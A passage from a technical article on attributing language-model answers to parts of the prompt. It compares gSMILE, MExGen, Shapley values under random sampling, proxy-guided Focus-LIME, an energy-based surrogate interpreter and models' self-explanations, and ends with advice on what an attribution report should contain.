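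The study measures faithfulness as the correlation between the models' published benchmark accuracy and their agreement with the marked keywords, which is little evidence of dependence. The correlation of 0.994 comes from three models, two of which have nearly the same values, so it would be close to 1 or −1 for almost any values of the third. gSMILE doesn't read any attention weights, although Dehghani and colleagues describe the scores as the models' "attention".

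gSMILE also has a problem with chance. The team tests whether two answers differ by shuffling their word vectors between them, but two answers to the same prompt might also differ by that test. A better baseline would be the typical distance between repeated answers to the unaltered prompt.

The published version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MExGen, which offers several ways to compare the original answer with a new one. The simplest is the cosine between two vectors, each representing a whole answer. BERTScore compares the answers word by word, using vectors that reflect each word's context. BARTScore is the probability that a separate small model assigns to the original answer given the new one. MExGen scores whole sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or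 words, which keeps the number of queries manageable.

The final scores depend on both the queried model's new answers and how those answers are compared. The rank correlation between scores from text comparisons and scores from the model's own log-probabilities was 0.43 to 0.58 for summaries by a small open model and 0.44 to 0.47 for short answers by another open model. Two analysts who query the same generator but use different comparison methods could therefore rank its sources quite differently.

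The text comparisons can still find influential passages. The team deleted the highest-ranked text in steps, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the answer moved from the original. For Llama 3 8B on question answering, with only text available, the average effect was 54.9 to 57.0 for MExGen's three scoring rules and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP, an existing method. Plain leave-one-out scores produced the 54.9, so the more elaborate rules added little. The team measured these effects with the text comparison that PartitionSHAP uses, which if anything slightly favours PartitionSHAP.

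### Random answers and Shapley values

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, should divide the whole effect of the prompt among its sources. If h is the similarity between an answer from some of the sources and the original answer, the values for two sources a and b are

φ(a) = ½ [ h(a) − h(none) ] + ½ [ h(a, b) − h(b) ]

φ(b) = ½ [ h(b) − h(none) ] + ½ [ h(a, b) − h(a) ]

When the analyst adds the attributions for a and b, h(a) and h(b) cancel, leaving h(a, b) − h(none). The guarantee that the attributions add up to this difference is called efficiency. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that it can fail if the analyst queries the generator again each time they need a value, because the same prompt may produce a different answer.

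For example, let h(none) be 0.2, h(b) 0.5 and h(a, b) 1.0. Suppose a prompt with only source a gives 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second. Then φ(a) is 0.55 and φ(b) is 0.35, which add up to 0.90 instead of the correct 0.80. Storing the first answer and using it both times gives scores of 0.55 and 0.25, which add up correctly. Storing the second answer instead gives 0.45 and 0.35, which also add up correctly. Storage therefore fixes the total, but chance still affects how the scores divide the credit.

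Averaging several answers for each combination reduces the influence of randomness. Naudot and colleagues note that it doesn't restore efficiency, the Shapley guarantee that the scores add up to the correct total, if the analyst draws new answers each time. Storing and reusing the averages would restore it and make the individual scores less noisy. Another Shapley guarantee gives a score of zero to a source that never changes the measured value. With random answers, that value will often change even if the source has no real effect, so an irrelevant source can still get a nonzero score.

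The team had gpt-4.1-mini suggest a disease from a list of symptoms and calculated the scores from its answers. For ten symptoms, the full calculation takes 1,024 queries if the answers are stored and 10,240 if they are not. Shapley values are therefore impractical for a long document unless something first narrows the list of sources.

### Letting a proxy narrow the search

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy for this narrowing. The proxy scores the document's paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them into smaller pieces and repeats. The program then deletes random words from the remaining text, sends the altered versions to the target model, and fits a linear surrogate to the target's responses. The final scores come from those responses, but only words in the text selected by the proxy can receive one. AttriBoT used proxies in a similar way with open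 models.

The team tested this on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts. They deleted the highest-scoring words and measured the fall in the probability that GPT-4o gave to its original answer, averaged over deletions of 1 to 100 words:

| Method | Average fall for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| LIME on GPT-4o, whole contract | 0 |
| LIME on the proxy, whole contract | 0 |
| Focus-LIME with the proxy | 0.481 |
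| Focus-LIME without the proxy | 0.489 |

The zero in the second row is weak evidence against using a proxy's scores on their own. LIME also failed when it queried GPT-4o directly, apparently because a contract has thousands of words and the team used only 1,000 altered versions. There is no comparison in which the proxy does both the narrowing and the final scoring. The last two rows are more informative and suggest that the proxy found the relevant part of the contract almost as well as GPT-4o would have. Results were similar for DeepSeek V3 and for questions about research papers.

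The proxy may discard a passage that the target relied on. Querying the target about only the remaining passages can't correct this mistake, and the final scores may look convincing because they explain what remains. An inexpensive test would be to delete all the discarded passages at once and query the target again.

### A surrogate trained on the generator's answers

Rezaee and colleagues query the generator in advance instead of for each explanation. They collect its responses to many prompts and train an energy-based model to give each prompt-response pair a number, called its energy, that is low if the two belong together and high if they don't. The mismatched training pairs include fragments of prompts paired with fragments of other responses, so the model has to learn which sentences go together. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences so that the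 selected ones have low energy when paired with the chosen response sentence and the rest have high energy.

After training, the interpreter scores a new transcript without querying the generator. In the team's comparison, training took 20,000 queries and LIME took 1,000 per prompt, so the interpreter needed fewer queries in total beyond 20 prompts. But its scores depend on how the trained interpreter behaves. It has learned from the generator's responses, though not necessarily from responses to prompts with sentences missing. The team can add such responses during training but considers this optional. They describe the result as observational attribution, not causal modelling.

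The main tests of dependence used biographies that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote from lists of facts. The team gave each generator only the selected facts, then only the others, and used an entailment model to measure how well each new biography supported the original sentence. The table shows the first result minus the second, so higher is better:

| Who or what selected the facts | Llama's biographies | Gemma's biographies |
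|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME with new queries | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.083 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The interpreter did much better than chance and slightly worse than LIME, which did query the generator. The interpreter's lead over simple word matching disappeared when the team measured the original sentence's log-probability instead. On that measure, word matching scored 0.725 for both generators, compared with 0.124 and 0.204 for the interpreter. Word matching has an advantage there because the biographies repeat many words from the facts.

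The study's main results for GPT-4o-mini, its closed generator, come from comparing the interpreter's choices with importance ratings from other language models. These comparisons are evidence that the choices are plausible, but they are not evidence that GPT-4o-mini depended on them.

### Asking the generator for its reasons

An analyst can also ask the generator which sources it used. In the MExGen study, Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the parts of each article and asked the model that had summarised it to rank them by importance. They then deleted the top-ranked parts and measured the effect on the summary, as in their other tests. C-LIME in the table is their version of LIME, which deletes only a few parts at a time:

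| Model and articles | Measure | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B, XSUM | Log-probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, XSUM | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, CNN/Daily Mail | Log-probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
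| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The self-explanations never beat the deletion methods, although DeepSeek-V3's tied with leave-one-out in one test. Both models are well behind today's best models, and newer ones may do better.

The results on the biographies are more mixed. Llama's explanation of its own output scored 0.066, below the interpreter's 0.108. Gemma's scored 0.289, the best result in that table, although Rezaee and colleagues write that their method exceeded the self-explanations. On the other two measures, Gemma's self-explanations did much worse than the interpreter.

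Gemma explained its own biographies better than other models did, but both Gemma and Gemini explained Llama's biographies better than Llama did. If models could report how they had written a text, each should explain its own output best. A model can rank the facts behind a biography by reading the facts and the biography, whether or not it wrote the biography.

When a user asks a model why it wrote "1987", the model predicts new tokens from the conversation so far, so its answer is not a record of the original computation. The new tokens can attend to keys and values from the earlier text, so information about that computation may affect the answer. But the model doesn't keep a log of the old attention weights, the probabilities of the words it didn't choose, or the random draw. If the service has removed the hidden reasoning from the conversation, the model can't use that either. The most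 probable explanation may be the one a careful reader would give.

A self-explanation can still suggest a source to test. If the explanation cites the sentence about the move, the analyst can delete that sentence and count answers as before. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a developer could steer explanations to hide undesirable behaviour, and suggest that an outside party choose the altered prompts.

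### What to report

A report of proxy attributions should give readers enough information to tell which claims concern the proxy and which concern the generator. For the museum answer, it could contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | Model name and version, date of the transcript, temperature and reasoning settings |
| Proxy | Model name and exact version, chat template, numerical precision |
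| Transcript | Full user prompt, document and answer; system prompt and hidden reasoning missing |
| Scoring target | Log-probability of "1987" given the preceding text; one sentence deleted at a time |
| Proxy result | 3.81 for the sentence about the move |
| Check on the generator | "1987" in 47 of 50 runs with the sentence and 30 of 50 without it; difference 0.34, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.49; date and model version of the runs |

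In the entry for the check, the analyst should also explain what counted as the same answer and include any checks that failed. If the analyst didn't query the generator, they should state this in the report and conclude that the sentence made the answer more probable under the proxy, not that the generator used the sentence.
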